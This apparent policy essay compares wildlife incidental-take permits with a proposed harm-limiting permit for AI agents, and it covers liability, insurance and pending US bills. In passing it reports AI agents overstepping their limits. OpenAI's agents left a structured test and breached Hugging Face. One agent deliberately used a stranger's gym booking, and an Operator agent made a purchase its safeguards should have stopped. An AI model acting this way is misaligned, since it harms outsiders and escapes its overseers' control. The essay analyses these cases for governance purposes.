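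In *Union Neighbors United v. Jewell* (2016), a federal appeals court accepted the Service's reading of the Act, under which the company did not have to choose an affordable option that would kill fewer bats than its plan. But the court held that the Service had broken a separate law on environmental review by granting the permit without considering any such option.

The court accepted the Service's reading partly because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so another appeals court might now decide that practicable steps to save individual bats come first. That reading would make permits more expensive, but it seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "maximum extent practicable".

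### Monitoring, limits and the "no surprises" rule

Permit holders have to monitor how many animals they harm and report the results. Staff at a wind farm search the ground under the turbines, but scavengers remove some carcasses and searchers overlook others. Biologists correct for this by dividing the number found by *g*, the probability that a dead bat will turn up in a search:

Estimated deaths = carcasses found ÷ *g*

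Suppose that searchers cover half the area where bats fall, 70% of carcasses remain until the next search, and searchers spot 60% of those. The chance of finding any given carcass, *g*, is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21, so finding two bats suggests that nine or ten have died. Finding none is weak evidence that none died, because searchers would miss all of five carcasses about 31% of the time. Whether a wind farm appears to have exceeded its limit therefore depends a good deal on how thoroughly people searched.

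A permit covers only the amount of take it states. Further take is illegal, and the agency can suspend or revoke the permit. The plan usually requires the holder to act before reaching the limit, for example by slowing the turbines on more nights. The holder can also ask for a higher limit. The Kawailoa wind farm in Hawaii had permission to take 60 Hawaiian hoary bats over 20 years, but it was killing them much faster than expected. The government later raised the limit to 220 in return for more mitigation. Raising the limit may have been defensible if the population could bear the loss, but companies have less reason to stay below a limit if it rises when they reach it.

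The rules are much firmer about protecting the permit holder. In 1994 Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt announced a "no surprises" policy, which the agencies made a regulation in 1998. A plan has to provide for changes that people can reasonably anticipate, such as wildfires in a dry region. If something unforeseen happens, the government can't demand more land, water or money than the plan requires, as long as the holder is carrying out the plan properly. The public must then pay for any extra protection, or the species goes without it. The agency can still revoke the permit as a last resort if the activity would seriously endanger the species.

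Landowners valued this certainty. The government issued only 14 permits in the first decade but had approved more than 200 plans by August 1997. The assurance was probably not the only cause of the increase, since the government was also adding many species to the endangered list.

Ecologists objected that some plans last 50 years or more, and that nobody can know at the start what a species will need decades later. Supporters replied that fewer landowners would apply if the government could keep changing the terms, and that the animals on their land might then get no protection.

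### Do conservation plans work?

The largest early review, published in 1999 by Peter Kareiva and colleagues, involved 13 academics and 106 graduate students at eight American universities. They collected basic information on 208 plans and studied 43 in detail. The plans generally used the scientific information available, but basic facts were often missing, such as how many animals lived in the area or what share of the population the project would affect. Many plans also lacked the monitoring needed to tell whether they had worked. The study assessed the quality of the planning, so it couldn't show what happened to the animals afterwards.

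Plans that cover many species have a further weakness, which is that they often include species nobody has found on the site, and it is hard to write useful measures for those. Matthew Rahn, Holly Doremus and James Diffendorfer examined 22 such plans in 2006 and found that, on average, 41% of the species a plan covered had not been confirmed as present. A landowner has good reason to include these species, because the permit then protects the project if one of them turns up later.

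In a 2012 study, Christian Langpap and Joe Kerkvliet compared the official status of species with and without conservation plans. Species with plans were more likely to be recovering, and larger plans seemed to help more. This is the most encouraging evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Langpap and Kerkvliet tried to account for other differences between the two groups, but landowners and officials don't choose species for plans at random. A species' official status also depends partly on the judgement of the agency that approves the plans.

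The ban on take can encourage landowners who do not apply for permits to destroy potential habitat. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners close to colonies of the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines, were more likely to cut their trees and cut them younger. They apparently wanted to remove the timber before any birds arrived, so as to avoid restrictions. A permit with firm assurances could reduce this incentive, but only if landowners can afford one.

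Many people who need an incidental take permit cannot afford the conservation plan it requires. The National Law Review (2025) cites a 2022 study which found that large-scale plans had a median total cost of over $100 million, and that plans for single projects cost nearly $5 million on average. Both kinds could take years to complete. A large plan may cover a whole county and thousands of future building projects, so the cost per project can be reasonable. But someone who wants to build one house near a protected beetle is unlikely to have $5 million for a plan.

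### Marine mammals

The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 sets stricter limits on how much incidental harm the government can allow. Companies that use loud sound to search for oil under the seabed, for example, may disturb whales over a large area. They can get an authorisation only if they will take "small numbers" of a species or population and the total effect will be "negligible". Under the regulations, an effect is negligible if it is not reasonably likely to harm the population by affecting its yearly rates of survival or reproduction.

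These tests measure different things. Briefly disturbing most of a population might have a negligible effect on it, but the number of animals disturbed would not be small. Killing two breeding females could seriously affect a tiny population, even if two counted as a small number. The National Marine Fisheries Service has treated up to a third of a population as a small number, which is rather generous, although most authorisations allow animals to be disturbed rather than killed.

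The agency must also require the "least practicable adverse impact". In *NRDC v. Pritzker* (2016), a case about navy sonar, another federal appeals court held that this is a separate requirement, which a negligible impact does not satisfy by itself. Three weeks later, the *Buckeye* decision held that a company that offsets its effect on a species need not do everything else it practicably could. The law therefore requires practicable precautions more strictly for whales than for bats, even though the bats may belong to a more endangered species.

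Commercial fishing has its own rules, which use a formula for how many animals a population can lose to human causes each year while still reaching or maintaining a healthy size:

PBR = *N*<sub>min</sub> × ½*R*<sub>max</sub> × *F<sub>r</sub>*

PBR stands for potential biological removal. *N*<sub>min</sub> is a cautious estimate of the population, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the fastest rate at which it could grow. *F<sub>r</sub>* is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, which is lower for populations in greater danger. For 1,000 whales that could increase by 4% a year, with a recovery factor of 0.5, PBR is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 deaths a year. For the North Atlantic right whale, PBR is less than one death a year.

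The formula covers deaths from all human causes, so it accounts for cumulative harm that separate permits can miss. Ten fisheries that each kill two whales a year would look harmless individually, but together they would kill twice as many as this population could bear.

### Eagles and wind farms

Wind farms also kill eagles, which have their own law, the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act. Killing an eagle is a crime under that law only if the person acts knowingly or with wanton disregard for the consequences, but a civil penalty requires neither. The Fish and Wildlife Service has offered permits for incidental eagle deaths since 2009. The permits must be compatible with stable or increasing breeding populations.

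Golden eagles are doing less well than bald eagles, so permit holders generally have to prevent 1.2 golden eagle deaths for every one they cause. A wind farm that expects to kill five golden eagles must therefore prevent six deaths elsewhere, often by paying to modify power poles that electrocute the birds.

In 2024 the Service introduced general permits for wind farms in places with relatively few eagles. A company that meets the standard conditions can register for a five-year permit without a full individual review. It has to look for dead eagles and contribute to a programme that offsets the losses. If it finds four dead or injured eagles of one species in that time, it can't renew the general permit and has to apply for an individual one. The general permit is cheaper and quicker than a conservation plan, and the company knows in advance what will happen if it finds too many dead or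 injured eagles.

| | Endangered species | Marine mammals (excluding commercial fishing) | Eagles (general permit for wind farms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect allowed | No appreciable reduction in chances of survival and recovery | Small numbers and negligible impact | Compatible with stable or growing breeding populations |
| Precautions | Minimise and mitigate to the maximum extent practicable | Least practicable adverse impact | Standard conditions and a contribution to offsets |
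| Usual length | Up to several decades | One year, or up to five under special regulations | Five years |

Companies that kill eagles without a permit risk prosecution. In 2022 ESI Energy, a wind company that had not applied for permits, pleaded guilty after at least 150 eagles died at its sites over ten years. It paid more than $8 million in fines and restitution.

The system also depends on the government's willingness to issue permits. After President Trump ordered a review of wind power in January 2025, the Service issued no general eagle permits to wind farms for about a year, so operators who wanted to comply could not get the permits they needed. The National Law Review reports that the Service then issued 34 in the two weeks to 30 January 2026, shortly after industry groups had sued.

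### The Migratory Bird Treaty Act

ESI pleaded guilty under another law, the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which makes it illegal to kill, take or capture almost any wild bird native to the United States "by any means" without permission. The Act has no general permit system for incidental deaths, and courts and governments disagree about whether it covers them at all.

The basic offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of six months in prison and a $15,000 fine. It does not require a guilty mind. Someone who shoots a protected bird is guilty even if they believed it was a species that hunters may shoot.

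This makes the meaning of "kill" and "take" much more important. Most crimes require intention or recklessness, which protects people who cause harm by accident. Here the only such protection is the definition of the act. If that definition includes accidental deaths, anyone whose window, car or cat kills a bird has committed a crime. Scientists have estimated that cats kill about 2.4 billion birds a year in the United States, and that collisions with buildings kill about 600 million.

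Federal appeals courts have reached different answers:

- **New York, 1978.** A court upheld the conviction of FMC, a pesticide maker, after birds died on a pond that contained its waste.
- **Logging cases, 1991 and 1997.** Two courts held that the law did not prohibit logging that destroyed birds' habitat or indirectly killed them.
- **Kansas, 2010.** In *Apollo Energies*, a court held that the law covered birds that had died inside oil equipment, but only if the operator could have foreseen this. It overturned one conviction for deaths that had occurred before the operator knew of the problem.
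- **Texas, 2015.** A court overturned the conviction of CITGO, an oil company, over birds that had died in uncovered tanks. It held that people "take" birds only by acting deliberately and directly against them.

The Texas court distinguished the state of mind a crime requires from the act itself. A hunter need not know which species a bird belongs to, but must still do something to a bird, and on this view leaving a tank uncovered does not count. The Kansas court would avoid criminalising everyone by requiring that the harm be foreseeable. That seems the better way to separate an oil company that ignores warnings from a homeowner with a large window, although plenty of homeowners know that birds hit their windows. Prosecutors have generally avoided this difficulty by warning companies first and charging those that did nothing, so people have had to trust them not to enforce the law as broadly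 as they could.

The government's own position has changed with the party in power. Harvard EELP's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act*, a tracker run by Harvard's environmental law programme, gives the sequence:

| Date | Event | Did the government consider incidental killing illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The Obama administration issues a legal opinion | Yes |
| December 2017 | The Trump administration replaces it | No |
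| August 2020 | A federal judge in New York vacates the 2017 opinion | No, but the opinion no longer had legal force |
| January 2021 | The outgoing Trump administration issues a regulation | No |
| October 2021 | The Biden administration revokes the regulation, with effect from December | Yes |
| April 2025 | The second Trump administration reinstates the 2017 opinion | No |

Judge Valerie Caproni, who vacated the opinion, began her decision by saying that killing a mockingbird is "not only a sin" but also a crime. The Interior Department accepts that it cannot apply the reinstated opinion within her court's district. The Biden administration had also begun work on a permit system for incidental deaths, but the Fish and Wildlife Service dropped it in April 2025.

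In July 2025, however, the department announced that it would review whether bird deaths at wind farms were "incidental" takings under the same law. Harvard EELP notes that this seems inconsistent with the department's view that only intentional killing is illegal. A company might reasonably fear that officials would apply one rule to wind farms and another to oil wells.

The split among the appeals courts appears to remain unresolved in December 2026. A company that stops covering its waste tanks therefore risks being charged by a later administration for deaths that occur now, though the company would argue that it had relied on the government's opinion.

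### The return to purpose in 2026

The same dispute has now arisen over the Endangered Species Act. In April 2025 the two wildlife agencies proposed removing the definition of "harm" that the Supreme Court had upheld in *Sweet Home*, and they received about 358,000 public comments. Graham (2025) objected in *Ecology Law Quarterly* that the proposal contradicted decades of case law and the natural reading of the Act.

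The agencies published the final rule on 14 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 September. It rescinds their old definition of "harm" without replacing it. They explain in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) that the Court had found the definition reasonable but had not held that it was the best one. Since courts no longer defer to an agency's reading just because it is reasonable, the agencies concluded that they should follow the best reading, which they think was Scalia's.

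Holland & Hart's *ESA "Harm" Rescission* (2026) warned that this reasoning would narrow the ban well beyond habitat. That happened on the day the rule took effect, when the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, Brian Nesvik, told staff in a memo that an accidental killing is not take, however serious the result. He wrote that felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it unless the purpose is to kill or capture them, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity's *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) states that the marine agency has issued a similar memo.

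Nesvik's instruction replaces a test based largely on results with one based on purpose. Knowing for certain that an act will harm an animal isn't enough to make it a take. Under the instruction, a logger who sees an owl's nest and fells the tree anyway, wanting only the timber, has not taken the owl. Dan Ashe, who led the Service under President Obama, objected that this excuses people from "even consequences that can be easily predicted".

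If take must be purposeful, the hardest part of the 1982 amendment to explain is the word "incidental", because it isn't clear what take could be "incidental to, and not the purpose of" an activity. The agencies' example is a fishing crew that inevitably catches some endangered fish while trying to catch other fish. This partly answers the objection, because the crew mean to capture fish, while the logger does not mean to do anything to an animal. But the crew do not want the endangered fish. If that catch still counts as take, take does not always require a purpose to harm a protected animal. Congress also used a housing development as its model, so it seems unlikely that it was thinking mainly of fishing.

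A coalition of 21 attorneys general has sued, as have several environmental groups. On 7 October the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases without a trial (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*). The central issue in all four is whether take requires an intentional act against a particular animal. Bittel (2026), in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, still treated the new interpretation as current policy on 17 November. The judges do not seem to have ruled on the motions by early December.

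The agencies accept that landowners will no longer need a permit to damage habitat. Some commenters warned that people would then have much less reason to write conservation plans. The agencies answered that the law had never authorised them to require plans for habitat damage, that landowners can still make such plans voluntarily, and that federal projects must still avoid destroying critical habitat. They also did not change existing permits. A holder whose permit requires mitigation only for habitat damage might give it up, but the agencies called this speculative.

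A company planning a 30-year wind farm may still want a permit. Nesvik's instructions bind his staff but not the courts, so private groups can still sue over accidental deaths, and a later director could withdraw the instructions. But if the Service believes that killing bats by accident is legal, it may refuse to issue a permit for it, leaving the company without official protection if a court disagreed.

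## A permit for the incidental harms of AI agents

Nobody appears to have proposed an incidental take permit for AI agents, so the permit described here is based on an analogy with wildlife law. It would let a company run an agent that will probably harm some strangers if the company limits the harm, pays for it and keeps it below a stated amount.

The closest existing proposal limits computing power instead of harm. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a regulator that would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would trade permits to use that computing power, and those with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

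*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses approval systems modelled on the regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. Under these systems, a developer would have to argue, before starting to build a model, that it will be safe enough to release. An applicant for an incidental take permit instead admits at the outset that some harm will occur, and the permit states how much.

At least one article on AI already draws on wildlife law. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone compare abandoned AI-controlled objects with the Burmese pythons that pet owners released into the Florida Everglades. But their subject is abandonment, not permits for companies still running their machines.

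### From a conservation plan to a harm plan

Each part of a wildlife permit has a fairly natural counterpart for AI agents:

| Wildlife requirement | Duty on the developer |
|---|---|
| Describe the likely impact | Forecast how many strangers the agent will harm, and how badly |
| Consider alternatives | Explain what narrower permissions, backups, further safeguards or human workers would cost and prevent |
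| Minimise and mitigate | Prevent harm where practicable, then compensate for the rest |
| Assure funding | Hold enough reserves or insurance to pay the victims |
| Monitor | Count the harms and estimate how many the count misses |
| Stay within the limit | Accept a review if the harm exceeds the stated amount |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a method for the forecast. It recommends basing limits on the expected harm from misuse, and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the extra harm that AI makes possible. The method could also work for side effects, by comparing the damage the maintenance agent does with the damage done by the human technicians it replaces. If the agent does less, that is a good reason to issue a permit but not to reduce the victims' compensation.

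### A sample permit for 80 harms a year

In the data-loss example, safeguard A leaves 80 strangers a year with average losses of $2,000. A permit for the maintenance company could read:

1. The company may run its maintenance agent for up to 10 million tasks in the next 12 months.
2. This permit covers accidental damage to the data of up to 80 strangers, with total losses of up to $160,000.
3. It does not cover bodily injury, the deliberate use of a stranger's account, data or system without permission, or any other harm that helps the agent to complete a task.
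4. The company must keep safeguard A in operation and restrict the agent to its client's files wherever the task allows.
5. The company must restore each victim's data or pay for the full loss within 30 days of a valid claim, whether or not it was careless.
6. The company must keep $200,000 in reserve for claims, and carry $10 million of insurance against a single failure that harms many people.
7. The company must log the agent's changes, test each quarter what share of harms it detects, and publish an estimate of the total.
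8. If the estimate exceeds 30 harms in a quarter, the company must tell the regulator within three days. If it exceeds either limit in clause 2, the regulator will review the permit and may suspend it.
9. The company must apply for a new permit before it changes the underlying model.

Clause 2 limits the total loss as well as the number of victims because data losses, unlike bat deaths, can vary in severity, from a nuisance to the end of a business.

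The permit leaves out safeguard B, which fails the Hand formula. But a regulator applying the words "maximum extent practicable" might still require B if the company could easily afford it, and the cap would then be 30.

Because the company expects 80 harms a year, it would exceed a cap of 80 in about 47% of years by chance alone. That is tolerable if exceeding the cap leads to a review, but an automatic fine would be unfair. To have a 95% chance of staying within the cap, the company would have to reduce the expected number to about 67, for example by accepting only 8.4 million tasks.

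The quarterly warning is better at separating bad luck from a real change in the agent's error rate. The company would exceed 30 harms in only about 1% of quarters if the rate stayed the same, but in more than 90% if it doubled. These figures assume that the harms are independent and that the company detects all of them.

The maintenance company probably won't detect all the harms. Wind farms test their searchers by setting out carcasses and counting how many they find. The company could do something similar by damaging decoy files and counting how many its monitors catch. If they caught 40 out of 50, the detection rate would be 0.8, and 64 detected harms would suggest a true total of about 80.

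Under the permit, the company would pay $310,000 a year for safeguard A and compensation, the same as under strict liability. The permit adds scrutiny before the harm, a public count and a point at which somebody must reconsider. Those benefits would not justify the cost of a conservation plan for a single project, which averages nearly $5 million, about 31 times the yearly loss to strangers here. Most companies would need something closer to the general permits for wind farms that kill eagles, with standard conditions and a short registration form.

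### Whose purpose counts

A wildlife permit covers take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of," a lawful activity. For a wind farm, the only relevant purpose is the operator's, but a company's AI agent can have a different purpose from the company.

If only the company's purpose counted, a permit could cover almost any break-in, because companies rarely want their agents to break into anything. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, similarly separates harm that arose while someone used a system for its evident purpose from harm that arose through misuse, and puts the system's own errors in the first group. This is a sensible way to classify what people were doing, but it would put an agent that accidentally wiped a stranger's server in the same group as one that broke into the server to finish its job.

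Considering only the agent's purpose would leave a different loophole. A company might give its agent an unnecessarily heavy workload on a shared server, hoping to slow down a rival's website. The slowdown would be a side effect of the agent's work, even though the company intended it. A permit should therefore cover a harm only if it was incidental for both the agent and the company.

Wildlife law does not normally treat harm as incidental when it is the means to another end. A rancher who shoots a wolf to protect sheep can't call the death incidental, although the aim is to save the sheep. The same reasoning would apply to an agent's break-in, even if a lawyer objected that it was the agent's means rather than its purpose.

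Investigators could use the counterfactual test to check whether a harm served the agent's goal, but they could hardly rerun the agent for every claim. Clause 3 therefore excludes any deliberate use of a stranger's property without permission, which investigators can often establish from the logs. The company also could not excuse the agent's conduct by saying it did not know what the agent was doing. Ayres and Balkin would apply the same rule to contracts that an AI agent makes on someone's behalf.

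### The Hugging Face breach and the gym booking

The sample permit would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents deliberately used another company's systems. It would not have covered Hugging Face's repair costs either, even though they were a side effect, because they resulted from an act the permit excluded.

A permit might have been more useful before the breach. OpenAI would have had to forecast the risk to outsiders before running ExploitGym, and a regulator would presumably have permitted no intrusions. If the permit also required a review after any attack on OpenAI's own systems, the alarm on 27 June would have triggered one, and OpenAI would have needed the regulator's agreement to restart the tests on 7 July. But the regulator might have missed the significance of the message board too.

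OpenAI could argue that it was doing research. Eubanks explains in *Subverting Congress' Intent* that the Endangered Species Act has a separate permit for scientific research, which can authorise deliberate take. A similar permit for AI tests would be hard to justify, because OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face for consent, which a researcher cannot do with a wolf. Companies already hire security testers to attack their systems, and a regulator should not be able to consent on their behalf.

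The permit would not cover the gym booking either, because the agent deliberately used a stranger's booking. It would be absurd to expect Andrew to write a harm plan before booking a class, so any permit for personal assistants would have to belong to the company that supplies them.

The case also shows how much would depend on the definition of harm. If the agent had simply booked the last place before anyone else, another person would have missed the class, but nobody should need a permit for that. An AI regulator could expect arguments about whether delays, lost places and inconvenience count as harm, much like those over "harm" in wildlife law.

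### Where the analogy fails

Wildlife law mainly protects populations, so a company can make up for the animals it kills by saving others elsewhere. But rescuing Bob's photographs doesn't make up for deleting Alice's, because Alice has a claim of her own. The permit therefore cannot treat 80 victims as an acceptable loss to the public. It also cannot follow the *Buckeye* case, which let the company offset bat deaths it could practicably have prevented.

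Governments already license activities that are bound to injure some people, such as driving and running factories, but a licence to run a risk need not cancel the claims of those harmed. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a paper mill with a federal permit to discharge waste could still be sued by its neighbours under the law of the state where it operated. An AI permit could preserve individual claims in the same way. It should also limit repeated harm to one person, since 80 losses would be much harder to defend if the same neighbour suffered 50 of them.

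A permit for harms to people is easier to design than one for harms to animals, because people can accept compensation and give consent. Clause 5 replaces the preserved habitat of a conservation plan with payment to the actual victims. People could also post a machine-readable notice telling agents to keep away from their systems, and a company whose agent ignored it would lose the permit's protection. Payment can't make up for a death or make a leaked medical secret private again, so the permit should not cover those harms.

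Counting the harms is a more serious problem. Searchers at a wind farm know to look under the turbines, whereas someone who loses a file may never suspect an agent. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that a tax suits greenhouse gases because emissions are easy to measure, but that liability suits advanced AI better. A cap on harms needs similar measurements. If a company's detection rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, 40 detected harms might mean 50 or 200, and nobody could tell whether the company had complied with a limit of 80.

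Because of this difference, a numerical cap won't work for agents that operate on the open internet, at least until other people can trace those agents' actions. The maintenance agent works on systems that keep logs, so the solution there is to test the detection rate and publish the estimate.

Regulators also know more about bird deaths than about agents. Biologists have data from many wind farms, and surveying a turbine doesn't change how it runs, whereas an agent may behave differently in a test. Developers also replace models far more often than wind companies replace turbines. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 misbehaved far less often than Mythos 5, so a harm forecast for the older model would have been unreliable for the newer one.

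A permit can still work despite this lack of knowledge, but its design has to change. Permits should last a year or less, and a new model should require a new forecast. They should also have no equivalent of the "no surprises" policy, which makes the public pay when a conservation plan proves inadequate. The developer should pay for surprises because it knows much more about its agent than the government does.

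### Should a permit block lawsuits?

The Endangered Species Act gives nobody a right to damages for the killing of a bat, so a wildlife permit protects its holder only from penalties and court orders under the Act. But an AI permit that blocked lawsuits would take valuable compensation claims away from 80 identifiable people.

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence, so a company that followed its permit might still have to prove that it had been careful in other ways. Breaking a rule tends to matter more. According to an article in Lawfare, courts often treat the violation of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A company that switched off safeguard A would therefore be in a weak position.

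Congress can give official approval more force. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device blocked state-law claims about its design and labelling, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after a drug injection keep her award against the drug company, although federal regulators had approved the drug's label. Any law that created AI permits would have to state whether a permit blocks state-law claims.

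Some proposals offer protection from lawsuits in return for good practice, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. Certification would protect developers from liability when customers misuse their models. On its face, this protection would not cover the three cases here, in which the users gave the agents lawful tasks, so a stranger could still sue the developer.

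Americans for Responsible Innovation discuss a broader kind of immunity, which companies would earn through outside audits and disclosure. They also describe how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs in February 2025 without his approval, despite safeguards meant to make it ask before buying anything. This example shows a weakness of such immunity: if it depends on having good safeguards, people harmed when those safeguards fail get nothing. The permit would avoid this because clause 5 requires the company to pay even when it has done everything properly.

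There is still a case for some protection, because a lawyer could use the company's own forecast as proof that it knew of the risk, and that would give the company a reason to keep the forecast vague. The permit should therefore protect its holder from fines, prosecution and punitive damages for harms within the limits, as long as the forecast was honest, but it should not affect compensation.

### Price-Anderson and insurance

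American nuclear power has combined licences, compulsory insurance and limited liability since 1957. The industry had told Congress that private companies would leave the field unless the law limited their liability for accidents, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act.

According to Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), the Act requires each reactor operator to buy insurance that covers the first $500 million of harm. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to $131 million for each reactor. Henson puts the total available, including a federal contribution, at more than $13 billion. Operators must also give up their usual defences after what the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so victims have to prove only that the accident caused their losses.

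The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, tested the first layer. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and claims and legal costs eventually reached $71 million. But regulators decided that the accident did not meet the definition of an extraordinary occurrence, so the operators kept their defences. A compensation scheme for AI agents would do little for the 80 data-loss victims if it covered only extraordinary events.

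Henson would copy the main features for AI. Companies would need a licence and basic insurance, at a price start-ups could afford, and would be strictly liable for harm from some uses. A common pool would cover larger claims. Once the pool was empty, the companies would owe nothing more. Henson does not specify how large the basic insurance or the pool should be.

Suppose 50 companies with permits each carried $2 million of insurance and promised up to $500,000 to a shared pool. If one company's faulty update caused $10 million of losses, its insurer would pay $2 million and the 50 companies would pay $160,000 each. The scheme could cover losses of up to $27 million. If the update caused 20,000 people $40 million of losses, $13 million would go uncompensated.

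Friedman (2025) argues that AI firms should be collectively liable for catastrophic damage. Careful companies might resent paying for a rival's mistake, but Friedman says that sharing the cost gives firms a reason to watch one another. They may be good at this, since they understand the technology better than most regulators do.

The cap is harder to defend. Henson replies that victims can never recover more than a company owns, so unlimited liability offers them less than it appears to. This is true of a small company, but a rich one could pay the missing $13 million. It would be better to cap what each company contributes to other companies' failures and leave it fully liable for its own. A complete cap would also conflict with Gabriel Weil's argument in Noema that developers should pay for creating uninsurable risks, as well as for the harm that occurs.

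Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) identifies negligence, product liability, abnormally dangerous activities and employers' liability as the rules most relevant to the insurance markets it studies. If negligence is the only rule that applies, an insurer owes nothing to the 80 people harmed by a careful company. Clause 5 therefore has to create a duty to pay before the insurance in clause 6 can help them.

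AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for extreme losses. Investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is available in advance, which avoids the risk that a company goes bankrupt before it pays. The maintenance company would have little need for such a bond, but a developer whose agents run on hospital networks might need one.

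### Advance controls before Congress

None of the three main bills on controlling AI agents in advance would create such a permit, though each includes some parts of one.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and ignoring the order could cost a company $20 million a day. Serious incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. If the maintenance agent did $2,000 of damage to each stranger it harmed, it would have to harm 50,000 of them to reach the $100 million threshold.

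Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but the bill may not cover it. The bill's definition of an incident excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others, and that the prototype that did most of the damage was unreleased. The drafters should settle both questions if they want the bill to cover the breach.

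The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and blocking agents on an organisation's network. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a release from the office of the bill's Democratic sponsor, lists a continuous inventory of agents and proof of who built and operates each one. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Better identification would help victims find out whom to claim compensation from.

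The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, U.S. Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft from June, comes closest to requiring permission, with its registry of agent providers. Certification by an independent body would create a presumption that a provider had complied with its duties. However, the duty to avoid foreseeable harm covers only harm "to the user", so a provider could comply with it while its agent pushed strangers out of queues. The draft treats people who run their own agents as providers, which would include Andrew, but it applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers, and his gym presumably has fewer.

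| Permit element | AI Kill Switch Act | Stop Rogue AI Act | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | No | No | Registration for access to large platforms |
| Forecast of harm and alternatives | No | No | No |
| Prevention | Ability to shut systems down | Standards, mostly voluntary | Duties of care, mainly towards users |
| Compensation and assured funding | No | No | No |
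| Monitoring | Reports of serious incidents | Inventory, monitoring and logs | Records that users can request |
| Limit that triggers action | Yes, but only for very serious incidents | No | No number, but violations can lead to deregistration |

Another bill in Warner's wider package, the Secure AI Development Act, would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before their release (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). This would address the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped, but it would not compensate a stranger.

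The U.S. House of Representatives lists the Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass it this year, according to his office. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July, and Davis Wright Tremaine reported that it was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. None of the three bills appears to have passed either chamber by early December, and like the liability bills, they will lapse unless Congress passes them this session.
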